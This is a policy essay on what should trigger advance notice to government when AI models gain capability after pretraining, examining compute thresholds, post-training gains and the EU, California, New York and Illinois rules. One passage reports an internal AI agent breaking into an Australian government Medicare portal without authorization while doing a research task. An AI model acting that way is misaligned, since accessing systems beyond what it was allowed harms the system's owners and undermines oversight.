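# What Should Trigger Advance Notice to Government When AI Models Gain Capability After Pretraining

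## What advance notice is for and how models improve after pretraining

In AI regulation, advance notice is a developer's duty to tell a public authority about a powerful model before a stated event, such as the start of training or the model's first use. The developer does not need the authority's permission to proceed. The European Union has such a duty in force, and the United States had one under an executive order from 2023 until early 2025. Most of these duties identify powerful models by the computing power used to train them. That made good sense when most of a model's ability came from one enormous training run, but it makes less sense now that developers can raise a model's ability considerably after that run with little or no further training. Anyone drafting a notice duty therefore has to decide what should trigger it in place of, or in addition to, the computing power used in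 training.

Advance notice is meant to give government time to prepare. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic made a restricted release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. By then an early version, Mythos Preview, had been available inside the company for at least six weeks, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). With six weeks' notice, a government can test such a model, get software makers started on fixing the vulnerabilities, and ask how well the company guards the model against theft.

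### The parts of a notice duty

Consider an invented clause. A developer that expects to use more than 10^26 operations to train a model must inform the technology ministry thirty days before training starts, and must describe the planned run, the security around it and the tests that will follow. (An operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step on a pair of numbers, and 10^26 is a one with twenty-six zeros after it.)

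The trigger is the fact that starts the duty, here the plan for a run of that size. The word "expects" sets the knowledge standard, which is what the developer must know before the duty applies. A clause can apply once something has happened, such as a run passing 10^26, or once the developer expects it to happen. The second kind gives more warning, but the warning is only as good as the forecast. A company knows the size of a run it has budgeted for, but nobody can predict with much confidence which dangerous skills a half-trained model will have in three months. If only actual expectations count, a company can also avoid the duty by not making forecasts, so a careful drafter adds what the developer should reasonably have expected.

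The invented clause requires notice thirty days before training starts. The EU requires notice within two weeks after the trigger, so the notice could arrive after the model is already in use.

The notice should go to a named office with staff who can understand technical material. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) sorts the useful information about a model in use inside a company into four categories: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. A notice could use the same categories at most stages, although before training starts developers can only predict the model's capabilities. Trade secrets are less of an obstacle to notifying government than to publishing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by an expert group that the state's governor convened, concludes that developers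 can give sensitive commercial information to government at little risk if the government keeps it secure.

Finally, the clause has to specify what the authority may do with the notice. The authority might only file it, or it might ask questions, request access to test the model, or warn other agencies. If it may also forbid the event, the clause requires approval rather than just notice.

### Approval and incident reports

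Under an approval scheme, the developer may not proceed until the authority agrees. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publicly argued for such licensing in 2023. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that after the release of Mythos, the White House studied a process that would allow some models to be released only once they had been "proven safe", but settled in June 2026 for a voluntary scheme of access before release.

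Notice is much less burdensome for both sides. The authority doesn't have to make a decision by a deadline, and a mistaken notice only creates some paperwork, whereas a mistaken refusal blocks a product. A government can also require notice above one threshold and prohibit activity above a higher one. Under US Treasury rules on investment in Chinese AI companies, certain deals require notification if the AI system took more than 10^23 operations to train, and certain deals above 10^25 are unlawful, as Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn explain in *Beyond FLOPs*. A waiting period makes notice less distinct from a requirement for approval. If the developer must wait thirty days after giving notice, the authority can use that time to find some other legal ground for stopping the project, though the project can proceed if the authority doesn't respond.

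Incident reporting, by contrast, begins after a harm or malfunction has occurred. Even when its deadlines are short, such as the 72 hours under New York's law, a government may not learn of an incident for a long time. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that on 19 June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, working on a question about medical spending, broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. The company's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, but OpenAI didn't tell the agency until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox for public tip-offs. Staff opened the email a day and a half later. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the company has since conceded it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A 72-hour limit running from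 the company's discovery of the breach would have produced a report by mid-August, eight weeks after the breach and too late to prevent it.

### The life of one model

Take an imaginary model whose developer plans a first training run of 8 × 10^25 operations, a little under the 10^26 line.

That first run is pretraining. The model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. In pretraining, a program feeds it trillions of words and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next word slightly better. During the run, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at a given moment that staff can test or use. The pretrained model has learned a great deal about language, science and computer code, but it only continues whatever text it receives.

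Fine-tuning trains the same weights further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. This shifts the weights a little, and the model begins to follow instructions or gets better at one subject. Say this adds 10^24 operations, just over 1% of the number used in the first run.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, often ones with answers that a computer can check, like a mathematics problem or a program that must pass its tests. Training then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Models learn habits this way, such as reasoning at length before answering and going back after noticing an error. Suppose the developer spends 10^25 operations on this stage, which brings the total to 9.1 × 10^25. Unlike pretraining, this stage has no obvious end. A developer can keep adding tasks for months, with each checkpoint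 somewhat better than the last, so a drafter who wants to attach a duty to "completion" will struggle to define it.

From this point, a model can become able to do more without any change to its weights. Scaffolding is software around the model that lets it plan, keep notes and hand parts of a job to copies of itself. An engineer can write a simple version in an afternoon. Tool access connects the model to outside systems, such as a web browser, a computer that runs code or an email account. With tools, a model that could only describe how to do something can do it, and its mistakes affect the outside world as well as the text it produces.

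Inference compute is the computing power used to run the finished model. More of it lets a model reason for longer or make more attempts at a problem. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time therefore has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in fifty independent tries. Real attempts are rarely fully independent, since a model tends to repeat its mistakes, and a person or program has to recognise the right answer among the fifty. Even so, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the scaling of inference compute as widespread among developers, and notes substantial progress over the same period in agents that use tools and computers.

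In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model acquires much of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the training operations. If only the smaller model's own training is counted, the total may be 10^24 operations or less, which leaves out the operations used to train the larger model.

Internal use usually begins well before all this is finished. Staff use a checkpoint for work on the company's own code and experiments, which gives it access to valuable systems, sometimes with fewer safeguards than the public version will have. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* defines internal use to include released models that a company runs in-house with enhanced capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters, as well as unreleased models. Outsiders see very little of this use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*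 (2026) points out that it doesn't generate the signals that regulators can observe when a model is launched publicly.

Finally, release changes who can use the model. Customers build their own scaffolding and connect their own tools. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone with the hardware can also fine-tune them.

The hypothetical model's compute total ends at 9.1 × 10^25 operations. A notice requirement that starts at 10^26 would not have applied to it at any stage, however capable it had become.

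### Why a planned training run looked like the natural trigger

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the classic case for a compute threshold. Heim and Koessler wrote it while at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford, when the American and European thresholds were new.

Heim and Koessler observed that a large training run is expensive, planned in advance and measurable. At an optimistic chip rental price of $1.80 an hour, 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, and 10^25 a tenth of that, so a high enough threshold affects only companies that can afford the paperwork. A run that ties up tens of thousands of chips needs a budget, which gives the developer a strong reason to estimate its size correctly before committing the money. In Heim and Koessler's example, one chip running at its full rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations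 in a week, so a run of 10^26 would occupy ten thousand of them for about a year. The developer can calculate the total in advance from the design alone, because a standard language model needs roughly six operations per weight for each word fragment of training text. The company that rents out the chips can check the total without learning anything about the design.

Research on scaling laws had found that models improve predictably as training compute grows, and more capable models can do more harm. With given methods, a smaller training run produces a weaker model, so a developer could not easily evade a compute threshold. Heim and Koessler assessed other measures by the same criteria. They judged capability tests to be closer to actual risk, but hard to carry out, easy to game, difficult for outsiders to verify and unavailable before development. They therefore argued that compute should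 serve as a first filter to identify models that deserve notification and closer study, and should generally not determine which safeguards a developer must adopt.

Heim and Koessler cited work estimating that post-training methods could improve a model by as much as five to twenty times more training compute would. They nevertheless advised regulators to count only pretraining compute, because the scaling laws described pretraining, fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total, and recounting for every fine-tuned version would burden many small firms. Regulators could leave a margin of roughly a factor of ten for future methods. Heim and Koessler also thought it unlikely that post-training would let a model "leapfrog" others pretrained with orders of magnitude more compute, and they expected that if the link between compute and risk weakened, it would do so gradually.

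Within a year, that forecast was in doubt. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argued that enough inference compute might let a model below the threshold match those above it, but acknowledged that many of the techniques then in use hit a plateau. Policymakers moved more slowly. In June 2025 the California experts still thought that training compute might be the "most attractive option", as quoted in Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the threshold regimes it reviewed attached any duty to inference.

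Much of the 2024 argument still holds. Pretraining runs are as expensive as ever, they are still planned in advance, and their compute can still be counted. But a low compute count is now a less reliable sign of a weak model, and a notice duty based only on that count depends on it being reliable.

### Six tests for a trigger

A rival trigger has to catch what the pretraining count misses without losing too many of the count's advantages. California has already written some of the criteria for judging triggers into law. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists what the department must consider when reviewing the state's definitions: whether developers can tell before training or deployment that the law covers them, how simple that judgment is, and whether other parties can verify it. In *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report*, Arnold, Bullock and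 colleagues also want definitions to track risk and resist circumvention. Heim and Koessler worried about the burden of paperwork, which brings the number of criteria to six.

1. Does it fire early enough to act on? The measure is what the authority could still do on the day the notice arrives. A trigger at public release leaves little time even if the developer reports at once.
2. Can the developer know it has fired? A company can read a compute total off its own records. "A significant increase in capability" is another matter, and two honest engineers may disagree about it.
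3. Can an outsider check? If the only evidence sits inside the company, the authority depends on the company's candour, or on a whistleblower.
4. Does it catch the real jumps? A trigger can be early, clear and verifiable and still stay silent while a model becomes far more able through reinforcement learning or better scaffolding.
5. Does it avoid needless notices? Developers alter their models and the software around them constantly. An office that receives a notice for each change will soon stop reading them.
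6. Is it hard to avoid? Pistillo and Villalobos, whose work *Beyond Training* summarises, identify four ways to reach frontier ability from below a compute line: fine-tune a smaller model, reuse components of existing ones, expand a model already trained, or spend unusually heavily on inference. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn add that a developer might simply stop training just short of the line.

No trigger is likely to pass all six, because things that are easy to measure tend to be poor guides to risk. Heim and Koessler's answer was that a rough proxy may justify a light duty, but a heavy duty needs a precise measure. Notice is among the lightest duties, so a drafter can tolerate some false alarms and should worry more about missing models that ought to be reported.

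## Finding where recent capability jumps came from

A trigger will miss the real jumps in capability if its drafter is wrong about where they happen. AI is usually said to improve now "after pretraining", which tends to imply both that the gains arise in later stages, such as reinforcement learning or scaffolding, and that they need little extra computing power. Either claim can be true without the other. For example, a developer may use as many operations on reinforcement learning as it did on pretraining, or find a better pretraining recipe that improves the model with little extra computing power.

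If capability gains after pretraining take a lot of compute, a legislature can fix a compute threshold by counting the later operations too, but even a complete count will miss gains that take little compute.

### Measuring a gain in units of pretraining

An experiment is the clean way to tell which stage produced a gain. Researchers keep one pretrained model unchanged and make a second version with a single addition, such as a round of reinforcement learning or a web browser. They then give both versions the same tasks, with the same limits on time and attempts, so any difference in score must come from the addition.

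A difference in score is hard to interpret by itself because seven percentage points may be a lot on one test and very little on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) therefore proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the enhancement. Let P(C) be the score of a plain model trained with C operations, and P′(C) the score of that model with the enhancement. The compute-equivalent gain is the number G for which P(G × C) = P′(C).

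Suppose that models of one family, without scaffolding, score 30%, 40% and 50% on a set of programming tasks after training with 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 operations. Scaffolding raises the middle model's score from 40% to 47%. Each tenfold increase in training compute adds ten points, so a seven-point gain is equivalent to increasing compute by a factor of 10^0.7, or about five. With scaffolding, the middle model performs like one trained with 5 × 10^25 operations and tested without scaffolding.

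The result depends heavily on the test. If tenfold more compute had added only five points on these tasks, the same seven-point lift would have counted as a gain of about twenty-five (10^1.4). A large compute-equivalent gain may therefore mean that the enhancement is powerful, or just that pretraining does little for that skill. Multiplying gains together can also overstate their combined effect. A browser and a better prompt may each give a fivefold gain by fixing the same weakness, in which case using both gives much less than a twenty-five-fold gain.

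Davidson and colleagues used this unit to measure enhancements that other researchers had already published. They sorted these into tool use, prompting methods, scaffolding, solution selection (producing several answers and picking the best) and data generation. Most of the enhancements improved benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some by more than a twentyfold increase. Heim and Koessler relied on these estimates. The study supported the claim that the gains came after pretraining. It also supported the claim that they were inexpensive, since fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

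The unit remains more useful than the figures. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and they wrote before developers began using large-scale reinforcement learning to train models to reason. The 1% figure describes fine-tuning in 2023, so it can't be used to estimate what a developer now spends after pretraining.

### Reasoning models on nearly unchanged foundations

Outsiders mostly can't run the clean experiment on the leading commercial models because the companies don't release the pretrained versions. Since late 2026 they have had a partial substitute, pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before, so lower is better. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the loss is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word fragment that actually came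 next, then averaging the results. A loss of 0.904 corresponds to a typical probability of about 40% for the right fragment.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. This limitation makes loss useful for tracing where a capability gain came from. If two models have the same loss and one is far more capable, the extra capability very probably arose after pretraining.

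Kaplan gave several such pairs, shown below as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported them in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The capability scores come from AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one number. OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different texts, so the loss figures are comparable only within one company.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
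|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI trained its reasoning models o1 and o3 with large-scale reinforcement learning. The o1 model has the same loss as GPT-4o but scores 15.5 points higher. The o3 model beat GPT-4.5 by twelve points, although GPT-4.5 was a larger conventional model with clearly better pretraining. Scores rose 10.5 points across Anthropic's three Sonnet models with no visible change in pretraining.

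These numbers also give a rough analogue of the compute-equivalent gain. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and the score rose by ten points. The o3 model scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost no fall in loss, so the later stages of training raised the score by as much as slightly more than two further pretraining improvements of that size would. This estimate is weak because it relies on a line through only two points. Nobody outside OpenAI can convert it into training operations, because the company's chart of its losses doesn't include training compute, an omission Raschka regrets.

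According to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*, the AECI, Anthropic's version of the index, uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) adds that the test configurations differed too. According to 机器之心, Anthropic tested Claude models in its best internal setup and OpenAI's models as the public gets them. That difference is a good reason not to rank Claude against GPT with this table, but it matters much less for comparing GPT-4o with o1.

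The same pattern held over a longer period. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a commentary on the company's figures, finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. It concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. On the public index maintained by the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI's best score rose from 147.1 for o3 in April 2025 to 155.1 for GPT-5.2 Pro that December, a large gain given how little the company's pretraining had changed.

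Models with downloadable weights allow a broader check, because anyone can measure the loss of the pretrained version directly. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion weights. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on text from after the models' training data ended, then fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's index score from that loss and the model's release date. The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. With loss held fixed, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of that pace remained after accounting for pretraining (95% interval 35% to 75%).

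This regression attributes everything else that changed over time to the stages after pretraining. That could include better training tasks, more operations used for reinforcement learning, longer answers, or distillation from stronger models. Ivanov also doubts that the figure applies to closed models. Still, the method is very different from Kaplan's pairs, and it also attributes a large share of progress to sources outside pretraining.

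### Longer answers or better training

Reasoning models have had more reinforcement learning than their predecessors, and they write much longer answers, often with thousands of words of working before the result. The philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, has argued that most of their gain comes from the longer reasoning. To separate the effects of training and longer reasoning, one can compare a reasoning model with its predecessor when both write about the same amount. Any improvement at equal length comes from the training, and the rest of the gain appears only when the reasoning model is allowed to write more.

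If Ord is right, much of the new ability requires extra compute each time the model is used, rather than once during training. Users and evaluators who give the model little compute for thinking won't see that ability.

The problem with splitting the credit this way is that each factor's share depends on which one is counted first. In an invented example, an old model scores 20% with short answers and 25% with long ones, because it has never learned to use the extra room. A new model scores 30% with short answers and 60% with long ones. If training is counted first, it contributes 10 points and length contributes 30, which makes length the main cause. If length is counted first, it contributes 5 points and training contributes 35. Both calculations are correct, because the training taught the model to benefit from length, and so most of the gain comes from the two together.

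Public data are messier than that example. Epoch AI observed a speed-up around the arrival of reasoning models, but cautions that within the same few months developers scaled up inference compute, used reinforcement learning more heavily, and had their models produce reasoning text. A comparison between two released products may combine the effects of all these changes with those of a new base model and a different test setup. This is the main objection to any confident estimate of how much each factor contributed, including Ord's.

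One of the four measures that Epoch AI examined, based on the programming benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no speed-up. The benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that this is because recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such restricted conditions. If so, the gains after pretraining are uneven, and are largest on the kinds of task that developers train for, with the tools and number of attempts that developers assume.

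Some pairs of products differ almost only in inference compute. OpenAI's "Pro" models are versions of its ordinary models that use more compute on each answer. On Epoch AI's index, o3 scored 147.1 and o3-pro 147.5, while GPT-5 scored 150.0 and GPT-5 Pro 150.3. These differences are well within the margins of error. So once a model already reasons at length, more inference compute seems to add little to its average score across many benchmarks. It may add a lot on a few very hard problems, which are the ones a government would worry about, but an average tends to hide those gains.

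Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* concerns the cost of longer reasoning. A reader's comment on the article proposes comparing how fast the cost of running models on a set of tasks doubles with how fast the length of task they can complete doubles. If costs grow more slowly, developers aren't relying on ever higher spending for their progress. That result would be compatible with Ord's view, because longer reasoning could account for much of the improvement and remain affordable if each word of reasoning keeps getting cheaper.

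*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of posts by a pseudonymous writer, divides the index by company. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's stayed steady until late 2025, then also roughly doubled. nostalgebraist suggests that each company sped up once, when it started large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and that Anthropic did so later. Many observers instead credit Anthropic's speed-up to AI systems helping with AI research.

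Better reinforcement learning alone could explain both cases, but Anthropic's pretraining also improved over much the same period. Its loss fell from 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026. The break at Anthropic is therefore consistent with better reinforcement learning, better pretraining, or both.

### Pretraining speeds up again

OpenAI's own record now contradicts the view, common by 2025, that pretraining had run its course. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and argued that developers should use this measure, which the post calls log-perplexity, to inform shared safety standards. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model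 that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated how fast pretraining loss has fallen for METR, which evaluates AI models. They fitted two straight lines to the 13 models on OpenAI's list, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 to the 0.761 of OpenAI's current flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, would have taken six and a half years at the old pace, but takes eleven months at the new one.

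The exact multiple is uncertain because it comes from a handful of models on either side of the break. Radar Digital gives METR's range as four to ten times. The measure itself is also in doubt. Don't Worry About the Vase reports Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out text. That text comes from OpenAI's own codebase, and newer models train more on code, so some of the improvement may be specific to code. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can shift a per-token average. Ivanov's work eases the concern about code a little, because open models gave much the same result whether the test text was code, web pages or a mixture, but none of those models was OpenAI's.

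Others accept the curve but dispute what it means. The pseudonymous gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up its pretraining for two years. In gw's account, a model known as Spud delivered the gains from two years of accumulated research all at once in about March 2026, and OpenAI had plenty of unused computing power to build on it. A one-off catch-up makes the curve steeper for a while without lastingly changing the pace of progress.

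Anthropic's figures give this reading some support. Its models' loss fell by about 0.027 a year from Claude 1 in March 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. After a flat stretch, loss fell from 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 to 0.225 for Anthropic's best internal model that November. This is about 0.043 a year, roughly 1.6 times the earlier rate. If a general breakthrough had made pretraining seven times faster across the industry, we would expect a larger speedup at Anthropic. The comparison is only rough because it sets an internal model against released ones.

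OpenAI's loss began falling much faster in early 2026, but the general capability indices didn't speed up by a similar amount. METR's researchers suggest this may be because models differ in how well they use additional output, as the Swedish news site Techkoll reported in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). One possible explanation is that OpenAI's models climbed the index in 2024 and 2025 mostly by learning to use long reasoning, while their base models stayed about the same. In 2026 the base models may have improved quickly after most of the easy gains from longer reasoning had been made, so the total kept rising at a similar rate. The hypothesis comes from a research note that has had less review than METR's usual reports.

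Work after pretraining has continued to improve models in the meantime. According to figures in 机器之心, Anthropic had an internal model in August 2026 with a loss of 0.238 and an AECI score of 175.8. Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, scores 3.6 points higher, at 179.4, with almost the same loss, 0.237. Opus 5.5 also scores higher than the August model, at 177.4, even though its loss is worse, at 0.243.

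The claim that capability gains came after pretraining therefore depends on the period. It describes nearly all of OpenAI's gains between 2023 and late 2025, and it fits Anthropic's three Sonnet models well. In 2026, both companies improved pretraining and the later stages together. A notice duty would now be equally lopsided if it ignored pretraining or counted only pretraining.

### How many operations the 2026 models took

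Kaplan also disclosed in the post that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added that many took considerably fewer, and that people generally overestimate the number. The California and New York laws set their thresholds at 10^26 operations.

*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that McCandlish clarified that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning. If that is right, most of these models fall below the threshold even with the later stages counted.

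"Most" allows exceptions, and those may be the important models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that the statement is consistent with Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models, having used more than 10^26. Nesov guesses that the models below 10^26 include several versions of Opus, the next size down. If so, a threshold could still catch the largest models while missing others not far behind them.

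Kaplan attributes most of the growth in capability in recent years to better methods. Researchers call this algorithmic progress and measure it by how much less compute a later developer needs to reach the same ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025), the paper behind Epoch AI's index, estimates the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations one year would take about 1.7 × 10^25 the next, and a fixed compute threshold would no longer cover it.

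A single multiplier is too simple, however. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In an invented example, one change to a model's design reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 for a run of 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 for a run of 10^25. The leading companies get the full benefit because they do the largest runs, so an average drawn from frontier models may overstate how quickly a small developer or a university can reach a given level of ability on a modest budget.

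Compute still matters even when training runs use less of it. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since developers need enormous amounts for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. But a model's ability is now less closely tied to the number of operations in the run that produced it. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 operations, even if it put no limits on the pace of its own research. In that scenario, compute would shift from the run to the thousands of experiments that made the run efficient, and a count of operations for a single model would not include them.

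The claim about compute is therefore true in a narrow sense. Anthropic has reached frontier ability with fewer training operations than outsiders supposed, even counting the later stages of training. It doesn't follow that progress takes little compute overall, because reinforcement learning uses operations, long reasoning uses more with every answer, and the research behind an efficient run uses many more. Of the late gains described in this section, only those from the prompting, tools and simple scaffolding that Davidson and colleagues surveyed in 2023 clearly both came late and took little compute.

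### What only the developer can see

Outside estimates of training compute can be badly wrong, even when a careful analyst works from prices and chip specifications. Before Kaplan's post, Nesov had guessed that early versions of Opus 4 took about 3 × 10^26 operations on some 50,000 high-end chips. Afterwards he revised the hardware to about 25,000 chips, which is also a guess.

The division of compute between training stages is just as hard to observe. Anthropic has disclosed an upper limit on compute for all training, which doesn't show how much went to reinforcement learning. From outside, a model that used half of its compute after pretraining would look the same as one that used 2%. The two models need different rules, because a count of pretraining compute would include only half of the total for the first but nearly all of it for the second.

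An outsider also cannot always tell when pretraining ended. Nesov believes that OpenAI and Anthropic both pretrain existing base models further, so a new release may be an older base model with more pretraining and a new round of reinforcement learning. He guesses that Fable 5.2 was made this way from Fable 5. Kaplan mentions that a developer facing a cap on pretraining could also blur the stages by moving ordinary next-word prediction into the reinforcement learning stage. A clause that refers to "post-training" without defining it would let the developer decide where post-training begins.

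Only the developer has the base model and the checkpoints, knows how many operations separate one from the next, and can test each with the same tools and the same allowance for reasoning. It could run this controlled comparison at any time. As part of a notice, an authority could ask for scores on a fixed set of tests at the end of pretraining and at each major checkpoint since, along with the number of operations used in between.

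## Reading the triggers already in laws and bills

Existing laws require far less from developers than test scores from every checkpoint. Among the main laws on powerful models, only the European Union's AI Act can require a company to notify an authority about a particular model during its training. The American state laws mostly apply once a company releases a model, and the federal government relies on formally voluntary arrangements.

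The imaginary model whose training ended at 9.1 × 10^25 operations is a good test of each trigger. Suppose reinforcement learning made it much better at finding software vulnerabilities, and new tools, which required no training, then improved it further.

### The European Union's line at 10^25 operations

The AI Act reserves its strictest duties for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models, or if the European Commission designates it. Developers cannot tell from their own records whether a model has high-impact capabilities, so the article adds a presumption that it does once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations.

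Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets that condition, or after it becomes known that the model will. The notice goes to the Commission's AI Office, which has a dedicated mailbox, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025.

The "becomes known" clause makes this advance notice. The EU AI Act's *Recital 112* explains that training takes considerable planning and developers allocate computing power up front, so they can know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold. The recital's aim is for the AI Office to anticipate such models and start talking to developers early. It describes this as especially important for models whose weights the developer plans to publish, because compliance is harder to secure after publication.

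The developer of the imaginary model would have known from its budget that the run would pass 10^25. Its two weeks to notify would start when it settled the plan, perhaps months before pretraining finished. The duty works less well when the developer didn't plan to cross the threshold. A developer might pretrain a smaller model with 7 × 10^24 operations, then keep extending the reinforcement learning until that stage has used 4 × 10^24. The EU's count includes training after pretraining, so the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the developer has to notify. But it may have learned only a few days beforehand that the model would cross the threshold, and with two weeks to report, staff could be using the improved model before the Commission hears of it.

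A more serious weakness is that the notice duty applies only once per model. The Commission would hear about the imaginary model early, but Article 52 would not require a second notice when reinforcement learning later gave the model its new skill or when engineers connected the tools. Officials would know that a large model existed, but not that it had become much better at breaking into software. A voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, partly fills this gap. Developers who follow it give the AI Office a safety report by about the time the model goes on the market, and update the report when the model's capabilities change materially.

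For models below 10^25 the Act relies on the Commission's power to designate. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Besides compute, the criteria in Annex XIII include benchmark results, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and the number of business customers it has. A small model distilled from a much larger one could qualify. But designation can't substitute for notice, because the Commission has to know about a model before it can designate it, and it is much harder to find out about a checkpoint that only the developer's staff have used than about a product on sale.

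Article 51 lets the Commission amend the threshold as training methods and hardware improve. The Commission describes the 10^25 figure as "currently under review", though it remains in force. Raising the threshold would exempt developers whose models are no longer near the frontier, and lowering it would cover models that reach high capability with less compute. Neither change would require a second notice when a model already above the threshold improves.

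Recital 112 also lets a company argue, when it notifies, that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite passing the threshold. This suits a notice duty well because the company reports based on a simple count, and the argument about actual risk comes afterwards.

### Three state laws with one definition

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's model, and the amended act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has since passed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as intended to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy, by trusting companies to manage the risks while public bodies check their claims.

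All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. California's count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the three laws' transparency provisions substantially identical, so California's text can represent the other two on most points.

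SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report on its website about each new frontier model, or "substantially modified version" of an existing one, before or when it deploys the model. Deploying a model means making it available to third parties. A developer can comply by publishing the report at the moment of release, so the state may learn of the model at the same time as everyone else.

A capability jump after pretraining starts this duty only if the model's total compute exceeds 10^26 operations, the change is substantial, and the company offers the changed model to outsiders. The imaginary model, at 9.1 × 10^25, does not meet the compute condition. If its developer spent another 1.5 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, the total would reach 1.06 × 10^26 and the model would become a frontier model under the law, but the developer would not have to report until it released the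 model. If engineers then added the tools only for their colleagues, the developer would not have to report. SB 53 does not define "substantially modified", and the company is the first to decide whether a change qualifies.

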